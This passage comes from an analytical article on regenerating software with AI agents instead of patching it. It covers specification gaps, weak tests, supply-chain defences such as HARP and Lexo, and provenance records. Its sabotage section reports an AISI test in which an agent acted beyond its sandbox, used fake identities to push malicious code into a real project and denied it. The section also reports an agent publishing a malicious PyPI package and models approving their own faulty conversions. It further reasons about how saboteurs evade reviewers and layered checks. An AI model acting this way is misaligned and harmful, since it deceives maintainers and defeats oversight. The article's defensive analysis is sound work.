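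For the 31 tasks that scored below 6, another model compared the failed rebuild with the original code and rewrote the specification, up to three times. Paltenghi and Chandra kept whichever version scored highest, and the overall average rose to 5.74. That figure is flattering because the model saw the original code and the conditions that the rebuild had failed, and because keeping the best of up to four attempts raises a score even when the specification doesn't improve. The average for those 31 tasks rose from 3.93 to 4.68 in the first round, which is probably a fairer measure of the gain, though some of it may still be luck. In ordinary regeneration, developers can refine a specification this way only if they still have the old code.

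The rebuilding agent may also have had help from the change's test files. According to the instructions for writing specifications, these files are already in the project, so the agent could presumably read them.

### Failed rebuilds that agree with each other

In AfterVibe, Paltenghi and Chandra also had the agent rebuild each change three times from the same specification, then compared the rebuilds' text on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of successful rebuilds averaged 0.89 and pairs of failed rebuilds 0.86. Unrelated patches scored 0.18 on a slightly different version of the measure.

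The failed rebuilds suggest that generating code several times and looking for disagreements would often miss gaps in a specification, because agents working from the same incomplete description tend to fill the gaps in the same way. If the specification for the shop's payment function omits the guard, three rebuilds could all lack it, and comparing them would not reveal the omission. The evidence is limited because one model wrote all the rebuilds. Also, a rebuild counted as failed if it scored below 5.5, so two failures could be similar because both were mostly right.

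Paltenghi and Chandra also ran the tests on code that should fail, to find out whether the tests could detect wrong code.

| Code under test | Passed the test commands | Met the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original change | 100% | 100% |
| Original change with about half removed | 42.4% | 47.0% |
| Project before the change | 58.0% | 0% |
| Code from an unrelated change | 51.4% | 1.4% |

The session's test commands passed on unrelated code about half the time. Many of them predate the change and check something general, such as whether the program builds. In 58% of tasks, an agent that changed nothing would have earned the full three points for tests. A reviewer therefore learns little from hearing that the regenerated code passes the tests the developer ran, unless they know what those tests check.

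The conditions did much better at rejecting unrelated code, and Paltenghi and Chandra take this as evidence that the conditions are valid. In the second row, where a model deleted about half of each change, the remaining code still passed in 47% of cases. Some of the deleted parts may not have mattered, but these checks were weakest at detecting the most likely fault in regenerated code, which is a missing piece of behaviour in an otherwise sound program.

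### How 99.8% of checks can pass while one project in thirteen fails

Singla and Davis (2026) studied a narrower kind of regeneration. Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code that many projects share, and often use only a small part of each. Singla and Davis had an agent remove a package from a project and write just the functions the project needed. They did this for nine JavaScript packages in 20 projects each, or 180 project-package pairs in total.

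Before the replacement, the projects passed 64,634 checks, including tests, builds and automatic style checks. Afterwards they passed 64,477 of these, or 99.8%. Every check still passed in 166 of the 180 pairs, and at least one failed in the other 14.

Both figures are correct because a pair needs only one failed check to count as a failure, and the average pair had 359 checks. In fact, the failures could easily have affected far more pairs. If the 157 failed checks had fallen at random among pairs of equal size, the share of pairs with at least one would have been

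1 − (1 − 157/64,634)³⁵⁹ ≈ 58%

Instead, most of the failures came from a few projects:

| Pairs | Failed checks |
|---|---|
| 4 pairs with lodash, a general-purpose toolkit | 104 |
| 1 pair with change-case, which converts text between naming styles | 37 |
| 9 other pairs | 16 |
| Remaining 166 pairs | 0 |

The rate per project is more useful to a maintainer who wants to replace a package in one project. The rate per check also depends on what the projects happened to test. The 20 projects that used change-case supplied almost a third of all the checks, and many checks in any project probably never use the package.

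The agent could run the checks while it worked and correct its code when one failed, so most of the 14 failures were problems it could have detected but didn't fix. It typically handled the common case and got an unusual one wrong, such as ordering prerelease versions of software or copying deeply nested data. Singla and Davis could see these mistakes when the tests included the unusual case, but they did not look for mistakes in cases the tests left out. They claim only that the replacements preserve the behaviour that each project's own checks observe.

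### From one module to a whole library

The closest published example of routine regeneration involves a 239-line module in a forecasting library. According to Treude, Thomas Bartz-Beielstein deleted the module and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, the decisions behind it, its public interface and its evaluations. All three versions passed all 37 evaluations.

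The records ran to 805 lines (453 of them evaluation code), which is 3.4 lines for every line of the module. The ratio might fall for larger modules, and a team can reuse the records each time it regenerates the code. But someone has to keep them correct, and a reviewer who reads them instead of the code has more to read. The same evaluations were used to guide the agent and to approve its work, so the perfect result gives no information about behaviour outside them. Treude notes that the experiment covered a single module.

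In the rewrite of 86 services, which Treude also describes, the team used the old code as the specification and ran the same agent-written tests against both systems. It had to throw away the first set of tests because they checked nothing, a flaw that a list of passing results would not have shown.

Rebuilding a whole library from documents is much harder. In *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026), an AI model studied the structure of 29 Python libraries and wrote design documents for them. An agent then rebuilt each library from the documents, the names the tests needed, and 30% of the tests. The rebuilt libraries passed about a third of the tests the agent had not seen.

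That rate is weak evidence about the best agents, because the study used a small model that ran out of its allotted steps in 69% of runs. The comparison between documents is more useful. The rebuilt code passed 33.7% of the hidden tests when the agent had only a statement of what the library was for, and 35.8% when it also had detailed requirements and a description of the architecture, a difference that chance could explain. The fuller documents brought the division into modules closer to the original. Sas and colleagues conclude that they conveyed the program's structure without measurably improving its behaviour, although a stronger agent might have made better use of them. Good architecture documents may therefore not preserve what the code does in particular cases.

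### Why passing tests does not establish equivalence

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same output for every input that matters. For the shop's payment function, we can count the cases the tests leave out.

Suppose each request to the bank ends in one of three ways: the bank approves the charge, refuses it, or charges the card but its reply gets lost. The regenerated function stops at the first approval it receives or after six requests. There are 63 possible sequences of outcomes that end in an approval (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) and 64 that do not (2⁶), so the three tests cover three of the 127 sequences.

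In 119 of the 127 sequences, a reply gets lost while the function still has retries left. The two versions behave differently in all 119 because only the patched one has the guard. None of the three tests includes a lost reply. Four more tests would cover every remaining sequence in which the bank always replies, and the regenerated function would pass those too. Lost replies are rare, so the two versions would treat most orders identically, and the fault could go unnoticed for months before a customer complained.

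Testing functions one at a time can also miss faults. *SolBehave* (2026) compares each regenerated function with its original inside a completely regenerated program, because a fault in one function can corrupt data that another reads.

Two pieces of code can, however, have very different text and still behave the same. *VeriLadder* (2026) had two AI models rebuild hardware designs, which people write in a programming-like language, from the same refined specifications. Both models succeeded for 1,012 of 1,460 designs. For the typical design, the two models' texts had a similarity of only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a verification tool confirmed that both were equivalent to the original. Regeneration can therefore preserve behaviour exactly, but few ordinary programs come with a specification and a checker good enough to confirm it.

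### Which behaviour disappears

Regenerated code is most likely to lose behaviour that concerns what the program must refuse to do or how it responds when something goes wrong, because people describing a program tend to concentrate on what it does when all goes well.

The best evidence comes from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) had one AI model describe existing contracts and another rebuild them from the descriptions. They then sent the same random transactions to the original and rebuilt contracts and counted how often the two responded the same way.

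The rebuilt contracts matched the originals on 55.6% of transactions when the model worked from a description of about 140 words, and on 91.0% when it worked from a document of about 1,700 words that stated every rule with exact values. Two other models did about as badly with the short descriptions, so the missing information mattered more than the choice of model. Even with the complete document, only 59% of contracts matched on every transaction sampled, so, as with the replaced packages, many programs were wrong somewhere despite a high average.

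An AI audit found that the typical short description left out about 15 of the contract's own rules. To see which omissions mattered most, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues gave the rebuilding model the answer to one question at a time. Learning who may call which function raised the match by 5.8 percentage points, and learning when a call must fail raised it by 5.3. Asking about anything unusual added 5.2 points and asking about caps added 4.5, while answers about fees and time windows made no difference on average. A team about to regenerate a module could reasonably start with the same questions. However, the model that answered them in the study could read the original contract, whereas people on a team may have forgotten some of the answers.

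Regenerated code can also gain unwanted rules. One contract let anyone pause it or withdraw from it, but its description didn't specify who had permission. The model that rebuilt it followed the usual convention and let only an owner pause it. The model also made withdrawals depend on a balance that the original did not use. The new contract matched the original on only 25% of transactions. A reviewer could easily approve such restrictions because they look like good practice.

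An AI model wrote these descriptions, which were often incomplete, and the audit found at least one false statement in 76 of 100. Careful human descriptions would probably have produced better results. But in the 24 cases without a false statement, answering the full set of questions helped at least as much, so omissions alone can make the results considerably worse.

The method of scoring can hide missing behaviour too. Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues also built a system that asks questions before it writes a contract. Its contracts matched the originals 95% of the time when they scored only the functions that every system in the comparison had implemented and left out contracts that any system failed to build. The figure fell to 73% when they counted every function of the original, included the contracts that failed to build, and required calls and their visible effects to match exactly. Exact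 matching alone accounted for 12 to 14 points of the fall. A claim about preserved behaviour is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether missing functions count as failures.

### Changed results and error handling

An agent that modernises old code may keep every function but still change the exact form of the results. In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) asked five models to update 100 files of WordPress, a program for running websites, to a newer version of the language PHP without changing how the files behaved. Before any changes, 83 of the files passed every check under the new version, but only 59 did after the best model had rewritten them.

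Most of the failures were easy to notice. For each model, 66 to 81% of the newly failing checks were in files that no longer loaded or that crashed on a tested path. The models were given one file at a time and couldn't run anything, and all five are now old. A current agent that runs its code would probably catch most of these errors.

The less obvious changes are more relevant. Some rewritten code returned the number 123 where the original had returned the text "123". In another file, the original returned an error object for an unsupported option, which the calling code expected, but the new version threw an exception. Throwing exceptions is a common modern style, and nothing in the file showed that other code relied on the error object.

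Number handling caused similar trouble in *Articulate but Wrong*, by Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026). In Python 2, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2, but the same line in Python 3 gives 2.5. The researchers gave 11 models short Python 2 functions to convert to Python 3 without changing their behaviour. In 57% of attempts on functions affected by this kind of change, the converted code gave a different result. The rate was 7% for simple functions that needed no conversion.

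Reddy and colleagues then showed each model its own code and asked whether it preserved the original behaviour. In 83 of the 262 cases where a trap had changed the behaviour (32%), the model wrongly answered yes. One model correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide differently but still approved the code. Several models caught all of their own mistakes, while one caught none. These were older models working on functions of at most ten lines, so the percentages are out of date. This type of mistake is still worth testing for, because the program runs normally and returns a plausible answer.

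### Removing old faults and unused code

Regeneration drops some features that a project is better off without. Singla and Davis found that the replacements offered 93% fewer functions and other features to the rest of the program than the original packages. The average replacement for lodash had about 19, compared with 306 in the package. A project with less code has less to audit and fewer places for vulnerabilities, and it no longer depends on the other packages that the original required.

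The project also stops receiving the package's later fixes. If someone discovers a security hole in the original, the project's maintainers have to notice, work out whether their version shares it, and fix it themselves. For this reason, Singla and Davis recommend recording where each replacement came from. They think regeneration suits narrow, stable and well-tested uses, and advise against relying on it without human review.

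Treude suggests that writing a clean program from current requirements could eliminate much of the awkward structure that builds up over years of patches. A team can get some of that benefit by tidying the existing code. In an informal experiment that Treude cites, reorganising a 17,000-line file meant that an agent had to read 83% less text to make the same later change.

Whether regeneration removes more faults than it adds depends on the state of the old code. In Mahmud's study, 17 of the 100 files failed at least one check before anyone changed them. The model that repaired the most files repaired 10 of these but broke 38 that had worked. Almost all the net damage was in files that didn't need changing for the new version of PHP. In the 26 files that did need changing, most models repaired about as many as they broke. Across all 100 files, Rector, a tool that applies predefined rules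 instead of rewriting the file, repaired 6 and broke 7.

Chad Fowler responds to the fear of losing hidden knowledge in *The Deletion Test*. He argues that people who are afraid to delete code usually don't know which behaviour is required or which failures are unacceptable. He calls these "evaluation problems" and says a team should solve them by recording what the program must do. This is sound advice, and following it would make a team safer even if it never regenerated any code. But it is hardest to follow for rules that everyone has forgotten, which may be recorded only in the old code.

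Someone also has to decide which oddities in the old code are faults. If the old code serves as the specification, as it did in the rewrite of 86 services, its bugs carry over. But an agent that corrects whatever looks wrong may remove behaviour that people need. Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues tested this with an automatic security audit that rewrote 86 of 94 regenerated contracts. The contracts' match with the originals fell from 95.3% to 82.5%. An AI model then classified a selection of 341 changes in behaviour, and judged that 14% blocked a real vulnerability while 80% broke a stated requirement. Nearly all of the justified fixes added a restriction, and the researchers suggest that the agent should have asked the client about each one.

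## Does regeneration hide sabotage or remove it?

Regeneration can remove sabotage or hide it, depending on who is untrusted. If an outside contributor is the threat, a maintainer's own agent can write the feature again without the harmful part. But when the threat is the agent itself, or someone who can influence it, every line of the new program comes from a source the reviewer can't trust. Researchers have tested the first case on small libraries, with good results within narrow limits. There is much less evidence on the second case, and the most striking is a single incident from July 2026.

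### An untrusted contributor and a trusted agent

Latent Space gives a security argument for preferring prompts to pull requests. Suppose a stranger sends the shop a pull request that adds discount codes and also copies customers' card numbers to another server. The maintainer closes it and asks their own agent to add discount codes. Nothing in that request would lead the agent to write the code that copies card numbers.

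The shop lost its guard against double charging in the same way. The guard and the theft of card numbers both exist only in the code, and an agent working from a description tends to omit whatever the description leaves out. Regenerating a module can therefore also remove a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) that somebody added years ago. A team that wants this benefit has to write down every safeguard it wants to keep.

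*A Systematic Analysis of the Event Stream* (Arvanitis and Ntousakis, 2022) examines a real attack that regeneration might have stopped. In 2018 the owner of event-stream, a JavaScript package with about two million downloads a week, handed it to a volunteer, who made it depend on a second package. A later version of that package contained code to steal from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The code ran only inside Copay and only under certain conditions, so ordinary testing was very unlikely to reveal it. The malicious version stayed available for about seven weeks, until a stranger investigated an odd warning message. The attacker had first become a trusted maintainer, as the person behind the XZ backdoor did a few years later.

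### HARP: learning what a library does

*Supply-Chain Vulnerability Elimination via Active Learning and Regeneration* (Vasilakis, Benetopoulos et al., 2021) introduced regenerating libraries as a defence against such attacks. Its system, HARP, runs a suspect library in a controlled environment, chooses inputs, and observes the outputs. From these it infers a model of what the library does for the programs that use it, then writes a new library from the model. Harmful behaviour triggered only in a particular environment normally doesn't occur during this process, so it doesn't become part of the model.

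Arvanitis and Ntousakis think this technique would probably have worked against the event-stream attack, because the malicious package still did its advertised job correctly. Vasilakis is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent opinion.

HARP expresses its models in a small language for processing text and data streams. Using a small language makes the inference manageable, but someone has to design another before the method can handle another kind of library. *Automating Protections Against Software Supply-Chain Threats*, the research group's page at Brown University, says that HARP covers only certain kinds of computation and that the group has turned to language models to extend it.

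### Lexo: rebuilding without seeing the old code

*Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) made that change. Lexo gives an AI model a library's source code and prompts it for inputs that exercise each function, including unusual ones. It runs the original library on those inputs in isolation and records the results, including any errors. It also measures coverage, the share of the library's code that the inputs caused to run. If coverage is below 100%, Lexo prompts the model for more inputs, for up to three rounds.

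A separate instance of the model then receives the input-output pairs and the library's name, but not its source code. It writes a plan in ordinary language and then the new code. Lexo checks the new code against every pair, allows up to three revisions, and then runs the original developers' tests if there are any.

The pairs act as a barrier between the old code and the new because they can record that a function returned 7 when given 3 and 4, but not that it also read a file or contacted a server. Lexo also strips comments from the inputs, because the first model has read the suspect code and might have described the harmful part in a comment.

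Lamprou and colleagues tried this on a recreation of the malicious package from the event-stream attack. Lexo collected 13 pairs and reached 74% coverage without setting off the harmful code. The new version matched all 13 pairs and passed all five of event-stream's tests. The process took a little over ten minutes and cost about $0.10.

The 74% coverage, normally a reason to write more tests, kept the attack out of the new version because the attack was in the unexplored 26%. But Lexo can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate feature that rarely runs, so it could drop either.

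To see how well Lexo preserves ordinary behaviour, the researchers also ran it on 147 harmless libraries, using four different models.

| Model used by Lexo | Matched the pairs and passed the developers' tests | Matched the pairs but failed the tests | Did not match the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 15 | 129 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 14 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86 | 18 | 43 |

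Even with GPT-5 mini, Lexo failed on 61 libraries (41%), though it reported the failures rather than presenting the code as finished. For 18 of them, the new code matched all of the library's pairs but still contained a mistake that only the developers' own tests exposed. Those 18 make up 17% of the 104 libraries whose new code matched their pairs. The equivalent share for GPT-4o was 42%, so the best current models would probably do better than GPT-5 mini.

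HARP still did better than Lexo on the 17 libraries that HARP's creators had used to test it, rebuilding 14 correctly to Lexo's five.

### What the security tests show

Lamprou and colleagues ran the security tests on ten libraries drawn from known incidents, a research collection of malware, and examples they wrote themselves. One wasn't malicious but had caused trouble when its developer withdrew it from the public registry. The researchers inspected the new versions by hand and found no malicious behaviour. In several cases, a function that existed only to do harm became one that does nothing. The result would be more convincing if people who hadn't built Lexo had done the inspection.

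The researchers then tried a simpler approach, giving GPT-5 mini the malicious source code and asking for an equivalent library without the harmful part. The model succeeded with the simplest libraries but kept harmful code that looked like normal programming.

Steinberger's agent read the voice-calling code in the contributor's pull request before reimplementing the feature, which is closer to the approach that failed than to Lexo. A maintainer would get more protection by describing the feature in their own words to an agent that never sees the submitted code. But they would lose any useful details in the contributor's code, which is what Ronacher worries about.

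Lexo also has a narrow scope. It handles functions that only compute a result from their inputs, typically in libraries of up to about 150 lines. It rejects libraries that read the clock, open files or use the network. That would exclude the shop's payment function, which connects to a bank, and much of the code a saboteur would most like to change.

The method also does not remove harm from the results themselves. Suppose a currency converter always rounds in the attacker's favour. Lexo would record the wrong amounts as correct outputs and build a new converter with the same fault. Lamprou and colleagues do not try to stop such attacks unless the harm is dormant while Lexo is learning. They also assume that the AI model is trustworthy.

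In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) replaced packages with local code, partly because of attacks on packages. They cite the company Sonatype, which counted more than 454,000 newly identified malicious packages in 2025. In their view, regeneration shifts the problem from trusting a package's maintainer to checking the new code locally. They consider regeneration riskier for security-sensitive code, whose exact behaviour is hard to infer from how a project uses it.

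Regeneration also changes how far an attack can spread. An attacker who corrupts a popular package can reach thousands of projects at once, while a fault in one project's regenerated copy affects only that project. But thousands of users also watch a popular package, which is how the event-stream attack was discovered. If many projects generate their own copies with the same AI model, an attacker who corrupted the model could reach all of them, and outsiders would have no shared code to examine.

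### Harm written into the description

A trustworthy agent offers little protection if the request itself is harmful. A contributor might ask for the shop's software to treat an order as paid when the bank doesn't reply within two seconds, so that customers don't have to wait. The request sounds helpful, and an agent could implement it faithfully and write tests to match. Anyone who could delay the bank's reply would then get free goods. Regenerating the function wouldn't remove the flaw, because it is part of the specification.

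Safety checks built into agents may not catch this kind of request. *CIBER* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that write and run code, found that harmful logic got through more often as a description than as explicit code. The benchmark tested only agents and their filters, so it doesn't show how well a human maintainer would judge the same description. A person may do better, because a two-sentence request is much easier to question than a 600-line module. The shop's maintainer might well ask what happens to orders whose replies arrive late.

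A description can also contain instructions meant for the agent instead of the maintainer, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent follows them, it is no longer a trusted agent, even though the maintainer chose it and has good reason to think it reliable.

### An untrusted agent

When an agent patches the old program, A0, by applying a diff, d, any new harm must come from d, though d may trigger something already in A0. When the agent generates the new program as A1 = G(S1), harm can come from the generator G, the specification S1, or any tool or document the agent uses, and it can be on any line. A reviewer who distrusts the agent therefore has to examine the whole module after a rewrite, but mainly the new lines after a patch, because the rest of the patched version came from elsewhere and has been in use for some time.

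The team still has the old program, and comparing its behaviour with the new program's helps catch accidental differences. But a saboteur can make the new program behave identically until some rare condition occurs. Lexo removes dormant harmful code because it builds the new program only from behaviour it has observed, and dormant code doesn't affect that behaviour. Testing also covers only observed behaviour, so it misses dormant harmful code that the agent itself adds, and the team accepts that code with the rest. If the agent also wrote the tests, they deserve no more trust than the program. Ken Thompson raised a similar problem in 1984 about compilers, the tools that turn source code into runnable programs.

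An agent can also add harmful code without any attacker controlling it. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) presents a set of innocent-looking programming requests that had led GPT-4o, now an old model, to write code containing malicious web addresses. In a test with three other styles of instruction, about half of the requests still produced such code. The researchers had selected requests that caused the problem, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal use. Still, a reviewer can't rule out harmful code just because everyone involved is honest.

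### The attempt to get malicious code into a real project

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and described the results in its *Incident Report* (August 2026). In 122 runs with seven models, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

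In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted by a real open-source project. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, an article on the security company Socket's website, the agent wrongly believed this would help it enter the simulated network. It opened a pull request that offered a bug fix but also contained the malicious code, and it used invented identities to press for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

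The maintainer relied on more than the diff when refusing the code. A GitHub user noticed suspicious instructions in a related issue, ran the submitted code in an isolated environment, and warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation and had a second false account vouch for the code, but the maintainer concluded that it was malicious and closed the pull request. AISI acknowledges that several of the agents' attempts came close to succeeding and that alert people, rather than a technical safeguard, stopped them.

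To the maintainer, this agent was an untrusted contributor. A maintainer who wanted the bug fixed could have asked their own agent to fix it, and the malicious code might have gone no further, provided their agent ignored the instructions the attacking agent had left for other coding agents. But the stranger could examine the code only because it was in a public pull request. When a maintainer's agent regenerates code privately, outsiders see it after the merge, if at all.

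The agent was AISI's own, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone, so the incident is relevant to the case of an untrusted agent. It is only indirectly relevant, because the agent wasn't regenerating a program and had no permission to merge code. An agent that already writes a project's code would not need invented identities to get its work considered.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. Willison (2026) finds the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given those conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that it couldn't finish the exercise by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in some runs without that fault too. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

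The runs weren't independent either, because some agents left accounts and instructions that later ones found and used. So 10 runs in 122 is a poor estimate of how often agents would sabotage a program in ordinary work.

A single refusal also doesn't show how often maintainers catch such attempts. Even if they caught only one in 20, this attempt would have had a 5% chance of failing. The case does show that an agent can attempt sabotage without anyone asking for it, and that people can stop it.

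Gooding contrasts it with a test by Anthropic in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. No person had to approve the package first, and it ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. The contrast supports keeping a human approval step, but the two incidents differ in too many ways to show how much that step helped.

### Why sabotage is harder to catch than accidents

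Programmers don't choose where their mistakes go, but saboteurs do. Suppose reviewers catch faults of type i with probability pᵢ, and the share of accidental faults of that type is wᵢ. Their detection rates are then

accidental faults: w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

deliberate faults: the smallest of p₁, p₂, … pₙ

The second line assumes that the saboteur knows which faults reviewers tend to miss and can use any of them. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection, 52% the logic bug and 21% the unchecked quantity. If accidental faults were spread evenly over these three types, reviewers would catch 46% of them. A saboteur would choose the unchecked quantity, which reviewers would catch only 21% of the time, or a fault that was even harder to spot, if they knew of one. Testing reviewers on accidental faults would therefore overstate their success rate against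 sabotage by more than a factor of two.

An accidental fault that needs an unusual condition does little harm, because the condition seldom occurs. The shop's missing guard costs a customer money only when a reply from the bank gets lost. A saboteur, however, can choose a condition they control. Suppose harmful code runs for one random request in a million. A check with 1,000 random requests, the number Di Santi used, has about a 0.1% chance of triggering it, but an attacker who knows the condition can trigger it at will.

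Adding checks also helps less against sabotage than against accidental faults. If two independent checks each miss half of accidental faults, only a quarter get past both. But a saboteur looks for a fault that both checks miss, and may be able to test candidates in advance. If an AI reviewer catches 90% of candidates, a saboteur with access to the same reviewer needs ten tries on average to find one it misses.

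Regeneration could also make sabotage harder to recognise even when reviewers find the fault, because honest agents often leave things out too. If a patch deletes the shop's guard against double charging, the diff shows two removed lines and the author has to explain them. But if the guard is missing from a regenerated function, the most likely explanation is that nobody wrote it into the specification, so a reviewer who notices the gap may restore the guard without suspecting anyone.

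### The missing measurements

None of the studies discussed so far measured how often people detect deliberate faults in regenerated code, or compared that rate with the rate for patches. Lamprou and colleagues looked for malicious behaviour they already knew about. Singla and Davis counted passing tests. The AISI incident involved one pull request, which added code to an existing project.

A good experiment would give skilled attackers the same harmful goal for patches and rewrites and let them choose the best fault for each, since a fault that stands out in a patch might be easy to miss in a rewrite. Reviewers would also need to see many sound changes, so that the researchers could count false alarms.

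Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers detect 50% of the deliberate faults in patches and 35% of those in rewrites, and each person reviews one faulty change. Researchers would need about 170 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Braz and colleagues had 146 participants in total.

It would be easier to measure how often a maintainer's agent copies harmful code from a pull request it has read. Researchers could give agents malicious pull requests in an isolated environment, ask them to reimplement the advertised features, and check which harmful behaviour survives. They could then repeat the test, giving the agents only a written description of each feature. The comparison between Lexo and GPT-5 mini was a small version of this experiment, but it used a model that is now out of date and libraries much simpler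 than most of the software maintainers have to protect.

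## Can records of origin replace the history that diffs provide?

Records of origin can replace some of the history that diffs provide. A team can use them to find out which agent wrote each line of a regenerated program, what prompt it was working from, and whether anyone changed the files afterwards. But the record of a new module won't explain a safeguard that existed only in the old one, and an accurate record of how an agent wrote some code doesn't make the code safe.

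### What people use line history for

A programmer puzzled by the shop's guard against double charging could run Git's blame command on it, open the commit that last changed those lines, and read about the customer who paid twice. After an agent regenerates the function, blame attributes seven of its nine lines to the regenerating commit. The guard is no longer in the file, so blame doesn't list it.

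The older history still exists. A programmer can run blame on the version before the rewrite, or search past commits for "already_charged", but they would first have to suspect that something was missing. Blame can also skip particular commits. This helps after an automatic reformatting, because each reformatted line has an obvious predecessor, but a rewritten line usually has none. If a team regenerates a module every month, blame will rarely show history from before the latest regeneration.

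Bisection finds the commit that broke something. The programmer gives Git a version that passes a test and a later one that fails, and Git picks a version halfway between them to test next. Each test rules out about half of the remaining commits, so 1,000 commits take about 10 tests. Bisection still works after a rewrite, because it tests whole versions rather than comparing their text. However, the programmer must then find the fault within the commit, which may mean examining 600 lines of a regenerated module instead of a 12-line patch. They can't easily narrow the search by putting half of the old module back, because the two versions divide the work differently.

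Researchers often trace bugs to their origin with SZZ, a method that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It starts with the commit that fixed a bug, takes the lines that the fix removed or altered, and uses blame to find the commit that last changed them. SZZ can mistake a commit that only reformatted the code for the bug's origin, as Leith (2026) notes in *Between the Commits*. After a full rewrite, it would trace bugs fixed later to the commit that regenerated the code, even if the agent had reproduced them from the old code.

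SZZ would also miss the shop's fault, because restoring the guard only adds lines and so gives the basic method nothing to trace. Anyone who used SZZ to compare regenerated code with patched code could therefore blame regeneration for old bugs and overlook the behaviour that regeneration removed. According to Treude, researchers have yet to study how regeneration affects the interpretation of commit histories.

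### Recording prompts and sessions

Several projects now try to record what the agent was doing when it wrote each line. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the AI code editor company Cursor, links ranges of lines to a model and to the conversation that produced them. It does not specify where teams should store the records or what should happen to them when programmers rearrange commits. Thoughtworks, in *Agent Trace* (2026), rated the draft "Assess", meaning teams should look into it but not necessarily try it yet.

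Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, handles rearranged commits. After each edit or command by an agent, it records which lines changed. It attaches these records to the next commit and updates them if someone later combines or moves commits. Conversations with the agent stay outside Git, on the developer's machine or in a separate store, so a team could keep the code but lose the conversations.

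A third tool, Entire, saves whole session transcripts on a separate branch of the project and links them to commits. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 of these sessions for *SWE-chat*, from more than 700 public projects whose developers had chosen to use Entire. Only about 59% of the code that agents produced in those sessions was committed. The transcripts also include the uncommitted code and the users' corrections and complaints.

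These tools identify who or what wrote a line better than blame alone does, but they don't restore the history that regeneration breaks. A programmer starts with blame to look up a line in Agent Trace, so every new line leads to the latest regeneration. In the shop example, the record would show that an agent wrote the payment function from a specification that called for five retries. The reason for the old guard would still be in an earlier commit that nothing in the new function points to.

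A transcript could help more if the agent had read the old code. It might show the agent noticing the guard and deciding it was redundant, which a reviewer could challenge. If the agent worked only from the specification, the transcript would contain no such decision.

### How much a transcript can tell a reviewer

Leith's study illustrates how much a commit history leaves out. Leith published the complete records of a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote over several weeks, in 210 commits and 25 sessions. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, tests caught an error before the code was committed. A reviewer with only the commits would see none of these errors, even though the errors could indicate which parts of the program were hard to get right.

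Leith also checked Claude's statements to the user against the program and its records. They were 94% accurate when Claude reported or verified a fact, but only 79% accurate when it proposed a design fix. Roughly one response in four or five contained at least one error. The figures come from a single project, but they are a good reason to treat a transcript as evidence of what the agent wrote at the time, and to check its explanations against the code.

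Another problem is length. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected average about 13 prompts and 110 agent actions, so reading one could easily take longer than reading the diff. A summary would be quicker to read, but *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. To address this, the project instructed the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts.

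*Lore* (2026) proposes putting the context of each decision in the commit message, where later agents and people can find it. That could have saved the guard if someone had read the messages before regenerating the function. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a system that records which test failure led to each change in a piece of code. Software can log that without relying on the agent's explanation, but it can't record reasons that didn't involve a test failure.

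It isn't clear how much reviewers would use records of origin. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether seeing the history of someone's work with an AI would affect how they reviewed the code.

Records are also missing for some of the most automated work. Instead of prompting agents themselves, some developers set up loops, which start an agent on a schedule or after an event such as a failed build. Advocates recommend that each loop keep a state file, a running record of its findings and progress. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan et al., 2026) searched 36,487 GitHub projects and confirmed loops in 217. Nearly all of these had committed the configuration that starts the loop, but the study found no loop state files on the main branches it searched.

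This doesn't necessarily mean the teams were careless. In 180 of the 217 projects, the loops ran mainly in response to events in the repository, mostly to review pull requests automatically. Such loops may have little state to save between runs. An AI-assisted inspection found signs of saved state in 35 of 256 projects, so some loops seem to keep it elsewhere. Either way, someone who later copies the repository to investigate a fault won't find a state file there.

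### Yegge and Danjou on tracing faults

Steve Yegge, a programmer who runs about forty agents around the clock on his online game Wyvern, has stopped trying to trace faults to individual commits. His agents produce roughly 175 commits a day, and a build takes half an hour. He used to test commits in batches of ten and bisect the failures, but his queue grew to 166. Now he will "just slam all the commits onto main", as Danjou quotes him in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, merging 120 to 150 at once and sending a swarm of agents to repair whatever breaks. He also doesn't read the code, according to a LinearB podcast.

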